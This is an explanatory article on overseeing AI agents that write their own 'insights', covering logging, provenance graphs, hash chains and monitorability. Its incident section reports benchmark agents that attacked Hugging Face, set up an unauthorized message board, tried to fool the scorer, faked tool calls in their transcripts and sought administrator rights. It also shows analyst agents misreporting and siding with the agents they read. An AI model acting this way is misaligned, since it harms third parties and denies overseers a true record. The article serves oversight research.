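# Transparency of AI agents that improve themselves with their own insights

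## How an agent improves itself with its own insights, and what an overseer needs to see

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. An AI agent combines such a model with a program that carries out the commands the model writes, for example in a web browser, a code repository or a company's order system. The program returns each result to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or runs out of steps. By default an agent starts every task from scratch, so if it misreads a form once, it will probably misread the same form next time.

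Since about 2023, researchers have built agents that learn from their own past tasks. After a task, the agent reviews the record of what it did and stores a short lesson, called an *insight*, for later use. No person has to write, approve or even read the insight. Commercial software now uses this method too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that IBM ships in its CUGA agent and in watsonx Orchestrate, a platform for business assistants. The paper also mentions a similar feature, called "dreaming", in Anthropic's managed agents. An *overseer* outside the agent, such as a manager, an auditor or perhaps a regulator, still has to judge its conduct. This is difficult because the agent keeps adding to its own instructions.

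### One turn of the loop

An expense claim from the IBM paper shows the whole loop. A user asked an assistant on watsonx Orchestrate to file a claim for $42.75 at a café, with a photo of the receipt in HEIC, an image format the expense system did not accept. The assistant tried to submit the claim before converting the photo, and ended up calling the submission tool twice. This *run*, a single attempt at a single task, took 13 steps. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of what the agent observed, wrote and did during the run. The *outcome* is the run's result, as measured by something other than the agent's own opinion. In this case, the outcome was two submissions when one would have been enough.

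In the next step, reflection, a language model reads the trajectory and writes an insight, here that the agent should convert unsupported receipts before submitting. The system saves it in the *insight store*. Later, another employee sends in a receipt as a TIFF file. The system searches the store, finds the insight and adds it to the model's input. This time the assistant converts the file to PDF first and submits once, in 10 steps. Jayaram and colleagues call this a single example. The two claims also differ, so the three saved steps don't measure how much the insight helped. The repeated call matters more than the extra steps, because in a finance system it could mean paying the same claim twice.

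Any step in this process can fail without anyone noticing. When IBM first connected the memory to CUGA, one path through the code never called the function that writes insights. A first evaluation on 50 tasks found no significant effect of memory on the pass rate. The team discovered only afterwards that the store had never grown past its initial contents, so the agent had learned nothing.

### Raw and condensed experience

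An agent can keep the trajectory itself, or something distilled from it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, call the first kind *raw experience*: detailed traces of observations, actions and rewards, which in their definition come from successful runs and which the agent can reread or imitate. *Condensed experience* is the second kind, the insights and summaries that a model draws from successes and failures alike. For the café receipt, the 13-step log would be raw experience and the sentence about converting files would be condensed. They write the use of both as one formula:

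$$y = \pi_{\theta}\big([x;\, M^{\text{raw}}(x);\, M^{\text{cond}}(x)]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the new task, for instance a customer's message. $M$ is everything the agent has stored, and $M(x)$ is the part that a search retrieves for this task. The superscripts distinguish raw items from condensed ones, and some systems supply only one kind. The square brackets and semicolons mean that the program joins the pieces into one long input. $\pi$ (for "policy") is the model, which turns that input into the output $y$, an answer or an action. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training has set.

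The weights stay fixed throughout, so whatever the agent has learned must sit in $M$. The formula covers reading from the store. For writing to it, *DeepEdu-F* (2026), a paper on agents for Vietnamese education, restates the update of one well-known system as a pair of equations. In the symbols of the first formula they come to this:

$$M_{t+1} = \mathrm{Edit}(M_t;\, \Delta_t) \quad \text{while} \quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$$

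$M_t$ is the store (a "playbook" in that system) before the agent has learned from task $t$, and $\Delta_t$ is the set of changes that the system distils from that task's trajectory and makes to the store. The weights $\theta$ do not change.

An overseer who has the fixed model and every past version of the store has everything that separates today's agent from last month's. This seems very useful for oversight, but it has two limitations. One is that the first formula doesn't require $y$ to depend on the condensed part. Zhao, Wang and colleagues call the degree of that dependence *experience faithfulness*, and they often found it weak for condensed experience. The other is that a review of the store can go out of date. Some systems build $M$ once and then freeze it, so an overseer can review it before release. In others, which the literature calls online, $M$ grows with every task, so a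 review is soon out of date.

### How systems write their insights

Most later designs cite *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, March 2023), which splits the work among three components. An Actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory, an Evaluator scores it, and a Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory and score and writes a note on what went wrong. The system appends the note to memory and the Actor tries again, until the Evaluator passes the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an agent fails a coding problem three times, writes that it keeps forgetting the case of an empty input list, and checks for one on the next attempt.

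Reflexion kept between one and three notes in memory and used them for further attempts at the same task. The Evaluator could be crude. In AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, it was a hand-written test that triggered reflection when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. With this test, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks after a dozen rounds of retries.

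ExpeL, also first circulated in 2023, carried insights across tasks. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *ExpeL*, first let the agent collect successes and failures on training tasks, using Reflexion for the retries. They then showed a language model either a failed and a successful run of the same task, or a batch of successes from different tasks, together with the current list of insights. The model could answer with four operations:

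- ADD puts a new insight on the list, with an importance count of two.
- EDIT rewrites an existing insight and raises its count by one.
- UPVOTE raises the count by one.
- DOWNVOTE lowers it by one, and at zero the program deletes the insight.

Two downvotes therefore remove a new insight. ExpeL keeps this count because even a successful run can be clumsy and lead to a wrong insight. At test time, ExpeL puts the entire list of insights into the prompt for every task, along with a few successful trajectories from similar tasks.

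By 2025 the field had turned to agents that learn during use, without correct answers to check against. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), built for web browsing and software repair, stores each insight as a title, a one-sentence description and a body of content. For a new task, it retrieves the items whose past tasks most resemble the current one and places them in the model's instructions. Afterwards, a language model reads the task and the trajectory and labels the run a success or a failure. The system then draws strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures, and adds them to the store without merging or deleting anything. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent.

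That is a solid gain, and the benchmark scored it independently. But the label the agent learned from was a model's judgment. According to a footnote, the system also uses the agent's own written thinking in place of the web pages it observed, because the pages are too long. An overseer who traces such an insight back may therefore find only the agent's account of a page.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, the playbook system behind the DeepEdu-F equations. Each playbook entry has an identifier, a small unit of content, and counts of how often it was helpful or harmful. A Generator attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it. A Reflector extracts insights from the trajectory, and a Curator turns them into a few new or changed entries. Ordinary code, not a language model, merges these into the playbook. A further step removes near-duplicates.

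This bookkeeping is meant to prevent a failure that Zhang and colleagues observed when a model rewrote its whole memory after each task. At step 60 of one test, the memory held 18,282 tokens (word fragments) and the agent scored 66.7 per cent. One step later, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens and the score fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent reached with no memory. Zhang and colleagues worry about the lost performance. The episode is worse for an overseer, because a single edit erased the conclusions recorded over sixty steps, unless somebody had kept the old version.

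ExpeL, ACE and IBM's pipeline all attach numbers to their insights, but none of these numbers establishes that an insight is correct. ExpeL tallies a model's votes on each insight. ACE counts how often the model marked an insight as helpful or harmful while it worked. IBM's pipeline has a model write one to three short lessons after each run, merges those that amount to the same advice, and measures recurrence by recording how many lessons went into each merged insight. In one test, 290 lessons became 191 insights, of which 144 rested on a single lesson.

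### Where an insight can end up

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints, and customers rate each chat from one to five stars. Ratings are middling when the agent asks for a photo of the damaged item and excellent when it immediately refunds a small order. After some weeks the agent writes: "For orders under £20, refund at once and skip the damage check; customers rate this highly." This is true, but the ratings only show whether customers were pleased, not whether the shop owed them a refund. A customer who invented the damage would also rate the chat highly.

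In this form the insight is text, as in every system described so far, but an insight can also be stored as code or in the model's weights. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025), a paper on what self-improving agents still lack, distinguishes methods that train the model's weights from methods that change the agent's source code, tools or memory. One of its examples is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that stored each new skill as executable code. The shop's agent could likewise write a function that approves any refund under £20. If the shop instead trained the model on the agent's five-star chats, the habit would pass into the weights, and there would be no sentence or function for anyone to read.

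Each of these is an *update*, a lasting change that the agent makes to itself, but they differ in how an overseer can check them. A sentence is the easiest to read, but the model may not follow it. Code takes more skill to read, but an overseer can run it against test cases, and once called, it runs as written regardless of how the model would have weighed the same advice. An overseer can't read a change in weights, and has to run experiments on the model's behaviour or its internal activity instead.

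### Four questions

An agent of this kind is transparent to the extent that an overseer can answer four questions about it:

1. What did the agent do, and with what outcome?
2. What did it conclude, and from what evidence?
3. Does that conclusion cause its later behaviour?
4. Did the update make results better or worse?

The shop's record of chats and payments shows what the agent did. The outcome is harder to judge because the agent's only measure is star ratings, which are the wrong measure. Somebody has to check a sample of refunds against what customers were actually owed. IBM's pipeline is right to use the benchmark's result, and never the model's own report, to decide whether a lesson counts as evidence from a success or a failure. Benchmarks provide these results automatically, but Jayaram and colleagues note that production logs rarely contain them.

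What the agent concluded seems even easier to see, since the insight is written in plain English. Ouyang and colleagues describe their memory items as human-interpretable, and Zhang and colleagues count interpretability among the advantages of working with text instead of weights. They are right about the conclusion, but the text can leave out the evidence behind it. The refund insight doesn't show how many chats it was based on, or whether the agent ever came across a small refund that turned out to be fraudulent. ExpeL's instructions to the model even include the line "Do not mention the trials in the rules", so that insights stay general. This is sensible for producing reusable advice, but it removes the evidence an auditor would look for.

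Some formats give an overseer more to check. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes an analysis after each run of what led to success or failure, followed by a guideline that states when it applies. In one example, the guideline is to look up people's addresses in the contacts tool before emailing those on a calendar invitation. An overseer can at least compare the analysis with the trajectory, though it is still an explanation that a model wrote afterwards about a single run.

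Even a clear insight supported by many runs can contain an error that most reviewers would miss. IBM's pipeline repeatedly derived the insight that the agent should keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the page limit. This is correct if the agent knows the limit, but the agent assumed 20 when the software's default was 5. It therefore took the first page of five items for the last one, stopped, and failed a task that it had passed without any memory. Most reviewers would have approved the insight, because the error was in the assumed limit, which was not in the text. The IBM team reworded the insight by hand so that the agent would set the page limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty. The agent then passed the task, and completion of the hardest group of tasks rose from 66.7 to 73.0 per cent.

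The overseer needs an experiment to find out whether the insight causes the behaviour. If the overseer deletes the refund insight and the agent still refunds small orders without checks, the leniency came from somewhere else, perhaps the model's original training, and reviewing the insight did not address the cause.

The same method of updating an agent can improve results on some tasks and not on others. On a customer-service benchmark, Allard and colleagues found that insights raised the success rate in retail from 43.3 to 47.5 per cent but lowered it in telecoms from 30.0 to 28.3 per cent. The share of telecoms tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts fell from 10 per cent to zero. The average over all domains rose slightly, so an overseer who saw only the average would have approved the change.

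*Transparency of outcomes* covers what happened and whether results improved, which an overseer can investigate without seeing the agent's thinking. *Transparency of reasoning* covers the agent's conclusions and their effects. The shop's accountants, who have never seen the insight store, could discover from the books that refunds have doubled. They could switch the agent off, but they could not tell which insight to remove or whether the agent was about to apply the same logic to larger orders. An overseer who could see every insight but had no reliable information about outcomes would see a courteous policy that seemed to please customers. If only one kind of transparency were available, outcomes would be the better choice because they can expose a mistake that sounds reasonable, though only after the shop has lost money.

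### What different overseers can see

Much of the hope for transparent reasoning rests on the *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer or an action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other institutions, argues that this text gives overseers a chance to spot an intent to misbehave, but that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. How well such checks work depends on the system's *monitorability*. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, defines this broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it functions as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines it more narrowly as a monitor's ability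 to predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour, such as deception. The narrower definition is easier to score because one can compare the monitor's predictions with the truth.

The broad definition suits self-improving agents better. The refund agent, for example, has no bad intent. It would write openly in its chain of thought that it will skip the check because the order is small and customers like quick refunds. A monitor looking for deceit would find none. It would need to know the shop's refund policy to notice anything wrong.

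How much of this an overseer can use depends on their access. An overseer who sees *outputs only*, such as a customer or a regulator without special powers, sees replies and refunds and can establish part of what the agent did. *Logs* show much more, because they add the trajectories, including tool calls and whatever chain of thought the model's provider discloses, and can include every version of the insight store. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that, in practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions, and that frontier models are generally but not perfectly monitorable. With access to *model internals*, meaning the weights and the activity inside the network as it runs, an overseer can also test whether an insight is having any effect inside the network.

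Different people often control the three levels. Zhao, Huang and colleagues designed ExpeL to work with leading models such as GPT-4, which were available only through a paid interface and whose weights were private. A shop that builds its agent on such a model has the logs and the insight store, but only the model's developer can look inside the model, and the developer may not know what the shop's agent has been writing to itself.

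Access also has to last. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring and investigation matter more for an agent with a growing insight store, because the audit took place before the agent had written most of its insights. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published in December 2026 by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, draws on the institute's tests of unreleased frontier models. It reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had anticipated.

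## Recording what the agent did

Monitoring an agent in use and investigating it after an incident both depend on records, which have to be set up in advance. The shop's records have to cover what the agent did for each customer and what it added to its insight store. They also have to link the two, so that an overseer can trace a suspicious refund, for example, to the insight that was in the model's input at the time.

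### From a log to a graph

The simplest record is an event log, which lists events in the order they happened. For a refund, it would contain the customer's message, the search of the insight store, the model's reasoning, the order lookup and the payment. The *harness*, the program that carries out the model's commands, can write this log without relying on the model because every message and command passes through it.

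Two general standards already describe such records. OpenTelemetry, which engineers use to monitor software that runs across many machines, represents a program's activity as *traces* made up of *spans*. A span is one operation with a start and an end, such as the order lookup, and can sit inside a longer span, such as the whole chat. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes where things come from. It distinguishes between entities (such as a document), activities (such as an edit to the document) and agents (whoever was responsible), and names the relations between them, such as use, generation and derivation.

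*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing AI agents and extends both standards to cover agents. It defines *execution provenance* as a structured, typed record of a run, drawn as a graph with two kinds of node. *Evidence units* are items whose content an overseer can compare with that of other items, such as the customer's message, a retrieved insight, the order record or the final reply. *Execution units* are events with an actor and a time interval, such as a reasoning step, a tool call or a search of memory. An ordinary log entry for the order lookup combines the call and its output, so the graph splits them into two nodes joined by an edge.

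The edges are worth recording because they show which steps led to which. A log can show that the agent retrieved the refund insight and then paid a refund, but not that the first led to the second. Wang and colleagues deliberately have no edge for "came after", because neighbouring log entries may be unrelated. In a similar example from *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the log entry for a deleted file would look the same whether the user asked for the deletion or a poisoned document led the agent to delete the file.

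Li, Zhang and their co-authors list six things an auditor needs to find out: where a risk entered, how it developed during the run, whether it persisted in memory, whether it spread to other agents, why the agent acted on it, and what harm followed. They rate ordinary logs as giving limited support for this, generic provenance graphs partial support, and only their own graph format, Agent-BOM, high support. The list is more useful than the ratings because they were rating their own work. Persistence in memory matters most for a self-improving agent, since a bad insight can sit in the store for weeks before a task retrieves it.

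### What influenced an action and what justified it

Wang and colleagues define nine relations between nodes, and the table applies them to an invented case. A customer tells the shop's agent that a £14.50 mug arrived broken, but has no photo. The agent retrieves the refund insight and pays at once.

| Relation | Meaning | In the refund case | How an overseer establishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness supplied an item to a step | The model received the refund insight along with the message | From the log |
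| Generate | A step produced an item | The refund call produced a payment confirmation | From the log |
| Update | A new version replaces an old one in the same place | The agent raises the limit in the insight from £20 to £40 | From the log, if the store keeps versions |
| Derive | An item's content is a copy, summary or other reworking of another's | The amount in the refund call comes from the order record | By comparing contents, or from the agent's own account |
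| Trigger | A step happened because of an item or an earlier step | Without the insight, the agent would have asked for a photo and paid nothing | By rerunning the task, unless the harness itself started the step |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an item or an earlier step | A different price on the order would have changed the amount paid | By rerunning the task with the item changed |
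| Support | One item's content gives good reason to accept a claim or an action | A photo of the broken mug would support the refund | By human or model judgment |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | The courier's record says the parcel never arrived | By human or model judgment |
| Invalidate | Newer evidence of sufficient authority makes an older item unfit to rely on | The manager decides that every refund needs a photo | By human or model judgment |

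The insight triggered the refund but did not support it. To test for support, a third party compares the insight with the condition for a refund, that the goods were damaged, and decides whether the insight gives reason to believe the condition was met. It doesn't, because customers' ratings are not evidence of whether a mug was damaged. To test for a trigger, somebody reruns the chat without the insight. Something can also support a refund without triggering it. If the customer had attached a photo, the photo would have supported the refund even if the agent never opened it. The insight would then only have sped up a refund that was coming anyway, which Wang and colleagues do not count as a trigger.

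They call a narrower view of the same graph *evidence tracing*. It keeps the edges for support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation but omits the causal and procedural ones. It also adds "candidate" links where content flowed from a piece of evidence into a claim but nobody has yet recorded whether the evidence supports the claim. This view is enough for a manager who wants to know whether the shop owed the customer £14.50. It would show that the refund was unsupported but not the insight that led to it, so preventing another such refund requires the full graph.

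The harness can reliably log the "use" and "generate" edges, but it can seldom log cause and cannot log support at all (see the last column of the table). Wang and colleagues therefore advise a company with a limited budget to log each step but nothing finer, and to spend the rest on making runs replayable and on writing clear instructions for the people who judge support. Logging every token would cost more and still not show whether the insight made a difference.

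They treat links that the agent itself reports as the weakest kind. If the agent writes "I am refunding this because of insight 112", the log proves only that the model wrote this sentence, not that the insight caused the refund. In graphs like Agent-BOM that include nodes for the agent's reasoning and decisions, the same is true of any edge based on what the agent wrote about itself.

### One refund, written out

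A log record for the mug could contain the fields below, one per row. The last two are there because the agent reflected on the chat afterwards and wrote a new insight.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier and times | Run 48213, 3 March, with the time of every step | What did the agent do, and when? | Nobody can match the chat to the payment or to insights written later |
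| Model version | Name and release of the model, its settings, version of the standing instructions | Did the update improve results? | A change of model can pass for an effect of the insight |
| Insights retrieved | No. 112, version 3: "For orders under £20, refund at once and skip the damage check; customers rate this highly." | Does the insight cause the behaviour? | Nobody knows which refunds the insight could have affected, or what to remove in a rerun |
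| Reasoning | "£14.50 is under the limit, so no photo needed. Refund now." | What did the agent conclude about this case? | A deliberate skip looks the same as an oversight |
| Tool calls | Order lookup, with the record it returned; refund of £14.50, with the payment confirmation | What did the agent do? | Only the reply to the customer remains, which may promise a refund that never went through |
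| Outcome | Five stars. Staff check on 20 March: no evidence of damage | What came of the run, and are results improving? | The overseer has only the star rating, which is the measure that misled the agent |
| Insight written | No. 131, version 1: "Refunds without a photo please customers; do the same for orders up to £40." Source: run 48213 | What did the agent conclude, and from what evidence? | A new instruction appears in the store with no date or origin |
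| Approver | None; saved automatically | Did anyone judge the update before it took effect? | Nobody can tell a reviewed change from an unreviewed one |

The staff check came 17 days after the chat, so the system has to accept late information about an old run. It should add that information as a new entry with the same run number and leave the original unchanged. If it overwrote the original, an overseer couldn't tell that the only outcome available on 3 March, when the agent wrote insight 131, was a five-star rating.

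The "insights retrieved" field needs the exact version of each insight's text. If it lists only "insight 112", a reader in June will find whatever version the store holds then, which may lack a caution that the earlier version contained. Even with the full text, the field shows only that the harness supplied the insight to the model.

### Making alterations visible

All of this assumes that the record is still the one the harness wrote. An employee might want to delete an embarrassing refund, or an agent with access to the log files might change them. To make such changes visible, engineers use a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find a different text that matches it. In a *hash chain*, each record's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

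$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is record number $i$, $H$ is the hash function, $h_i$ is the resulting fingerprint and $\|$ means joining two texts end to end. If somebody changes one digit in record 500, $h_{500}$ and every fingerprint after it change.

The chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log, because they can alter record 500 and recompute the rest of the chain. The shop needs to store the latest fingerprint outside its control, perhaps by sending it to its auditor every night. The auditor can later recompute the chain from the shop's records and compare the result with the fingerprint on file, without storing or reading any customer chats. Someone can still alter a new record undetected before the next fingerprint is sent, so the shop should send fingerprints more often if refunds are large.

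A hash chain also does not protect against a record that was false when the harness wrote it. *Attestation* addresses part of this problem. A party or device outside the agent signs a statement about what produced the record, for instance that a particular version of the harness was running on a particular machine. A second, independent record also helps. The shop's payment provider keeps its own list of refunds that the agent cannot access, and a refund that appears in only one of the two records needs explaining.

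A log's reliability depends on who writes it and who can edit it. If the harness writes the log to a place the agent cannot reach, the log is evidence of what the agent did. If the agent can edit the log, a clean one could mean either good conduct or a successful cover-up. If the agent writes the log itself, even an honest agent can leave out a step it misunderstood. Only the model can produce its chain of thought, so that part of the record has to come from the agent, but the harness can record tool calls and their results.

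Few systems seem to have such protection. Wang and colleagues found none in their survey whose published description reports tamper-evident or attested traces. They conclude that a trace without this protection deserves only as much trust as whoever holds it. They also identify two other gaps. First, few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses for it. Systems that check whether a claim has support mostly look at retrieved documents and final answers, while those that guard tool calls often don't examine support. Second, none of the 25 entries in their catalogue of benchmarks covers the complete chain from evidence through tools and memory to safety and recovery. There is also no agreed way to measure how complete a trace is, since the missing part is unrecorded.

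The survey has several limits, most of which it states. It started from 15 works already considered important and followed citations in both directions, so it may have missed systems that no work in this network cites. The works were screened and coded without an independent second coder. The finding about combined uses rests on a table that lists only each system's main purpose. Seventeen of the 71 works had not been peer reviewed, and these are concentrated in observability and runtime enforcement, where the survey reports its sharpest gaps. A commercial product could also protect its logs without anyone having published a paper about it, so it is safer to conclude that protection is rarely reported than that it is absent.

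### Reading logs in bulk

A shop with thousands of chats a week can't read them all. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at UK AISI and six other organisations, sets out a procedure for this problem. The steps are to define the purpose, prepare a database of logs, explore the logs, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it and use the results. A *scanner* is any automatic method for finding a pattern in logs, such as a simple text search or a language model with written instructions.

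In their worked example, a model had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, and the team wanted to know whether the test had measured its ability at all. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts by hand and found that the model sometimes refused to carry out key steps, calling them "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such cases but missed others, because models word their refusals in many ways. The team then had a language model classify whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first the classifying model sometimes continued the security challenge instead of grading the attempt, so the team rewrote its instructions.

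The team validated the scanner against labels assigned by one researcher. On 400 samples, it reached an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent had refused. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the scanner flags; 1 is perfect.) It chose the correct one of the four categories in 99.0 per cent of cases. These scores are very good, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, which is why the team thought one researcher's labels were enough. The team also used the validation results to improve the category definitions and then tested the new version on the same samples, so a fresh sample would give a fairer estimate. Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human raters for subjective questions and repeating the validation whenever the model behind the scanner changes.

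The most useful scanner for the refund agent is a few lines of code, with no language model, that list every run with a refund but no request for a photo and count how many of those runs had insight 112 in the input. A language model becomes useful for vaguer questions, such as whether the customer's story changed during the chat. The shop should then check a sample of the chats that the scanner did *not* flag, because it can miss half the doubtful stories even if every story it flags is doubtful.

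When preparing their database, the team removed empty and incomplete runs, which makes sense when comparing models on a test. An overseer should instead set incomplete runs aside and examine them separately. In the shop's logs, a run that stops halfway may be the one in which the agent paid the refund and crashed before recording it.

Detailed records also cost money and expose people's private information. Wang and colleagues list storage, privacy and annotation labour as drawbacks of fine-grained tracing, and Dubois and colleagues advise filtering out sensitive and personal data while preparing the logs. The refund logs would contain names, addresses and photographs of people's kitchens. Deleting a customer's details later would break a hash chain that covers them directly. To avoid this, the shop can keep the personal data in a separate file and log only a hash of the data combined with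 random text, so that nobody can guess the original by trial and error. It can then delete the file without breaking the chain. But the overseer loses the evidence in that file, which may include part of the justification for an insight.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers of these systems and organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

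These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

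The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its owner could keep no logs without breaching Article 12. An agent that screened job applicants would count. Six months is a rather short time to keep logs for an agent that learns, because an insight from January could still influence decisions in December, when the company may have already deleted the log of the run behind it. Article 12 also doesn't specify fields like those in the table above, or mention hash chains or any other way of making alterations visible.

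### Outsiders working from OpenAI's transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the later dates. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. An internal OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Transcripts of the attack existed, but OpenAI did not trace it to the agents until a week after its peak.

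OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they could learn in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the full chains of thought. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up among themselves without permission. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data.

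The message board matters for self-improving agents, although the agents using it were running a benchmark, not serving customers. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, but they left findings on the board, and later agents read and acted on them. The messages remained even if a technical reset returned the agent that wrote them to an earlier state. In effect, the board was a shared memory, though nobody had designed it as one. An overseer who logged only the official insight store would miss such notes.

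Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct much of what happened from the records. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They concluded from the chains of thought that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing the answers was a lesser motive. Many agents wrote openly that their actions were outside their task.

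The conclusion about motive is less certain than the count of agents. The investigators could not query the research prototype, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had removed access to it after the incident. They therefore couldn't rerun it without the message board, or with a benchmark that contained no impossible tasks, to see whether it would still have attacked. They had only the agents' own account of their reasons. In the survey's terms, the agents declared the links between motive and action or readers inferred them, so the investigators are right to write that the attack "seemed" to have this motive.

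They could estimate how much was missing because they had two separate records, the board and the transcripts. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. On this basis, they believe that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant board activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of it, because resets and early cut-offs had removed parts of many runs. Comparing records in this way can reveal gaps that are not visible in a single log, but it requires a second record. The board was also incomplete, because a small amount of communication took place elsewhere.

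The transcripts were weaker on timing, with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them instead and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They consider the method reasonably well validated, but warn that the times in their graphs may be slightly off. They also never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. Recording a timestamp for each step would have taken only a few bytes and avoided much of the work of estimating times.

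The agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such faked tool calls. The ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests, such as a command that should have returned "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". The true number is probably higher, because the automatic search missed several cases the investigators knew about. They found no large-scale deception, but they acknowledge that the best forgeries would be the hardest to detect. A hash chain would not have helped, since it would have preserved the false entries. To prevent such forgeries, commands have to be recorded at a point where the agent cannot interfere with what is logged.

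Agents may have altered the board's messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July, since by 19 July they had obtained administrator rights over the system that held them. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and they think it unlikely that the copy was altered much. They could have checked for changes if a fingerprint of the board had been stored elsewhere each night. The last fingerprint stored before the agents gained those rights would have covered every message posted up to then.

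There were also far too many transcripts for the team to read, so it used around $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI to have AI agents analyse them. These analysts produced well over a thousand pages. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The analysts also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues write that they saw no deliberate deception by their analysts but could not rule it out. They checked what they could by hand and had to trust the analysts for much of the rest. A scanner validated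 on human labels, as Dubois and colleagues recommend, would have reduced errors such as the overlooked data and the false differences. Using a model from another company might have reduced the bias towards the agents.

OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. It chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used similar boards since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after the period ended. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators took no payment apart from the credits, and they state that, except where noted, OpenAI withheld nothing else important to their conclusions. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the discussion forum LessWrong,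 one reader called the scope far too narrow, and another argued that a report the subject can edit is not independent in any normal sense. The criticism of the scope is fair, but OpenAI did supply a much larger set of transcripts after the investigators pointed out gaps in the first one, and the estimates of completeness above depend on that second set.

In this case, OpenAI decided whether anyone could look and which weeks they could look at. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

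## Tracing each insight to its evidence

Many memory systems supply an insight without the run it came from, so an overseer can struggle to judge the insight even with complete transcripts of the agent's runs. An insight that is easy to read can still be false, often because the agent has so little feedback to learn from. A benchmark labels a whole run a success or a failure, and a customer gives a whole chat one rating. A run may contain dozens of actions, and a single label or rating doesn't show which ones mattered, so the model that writes the insight has to guess.

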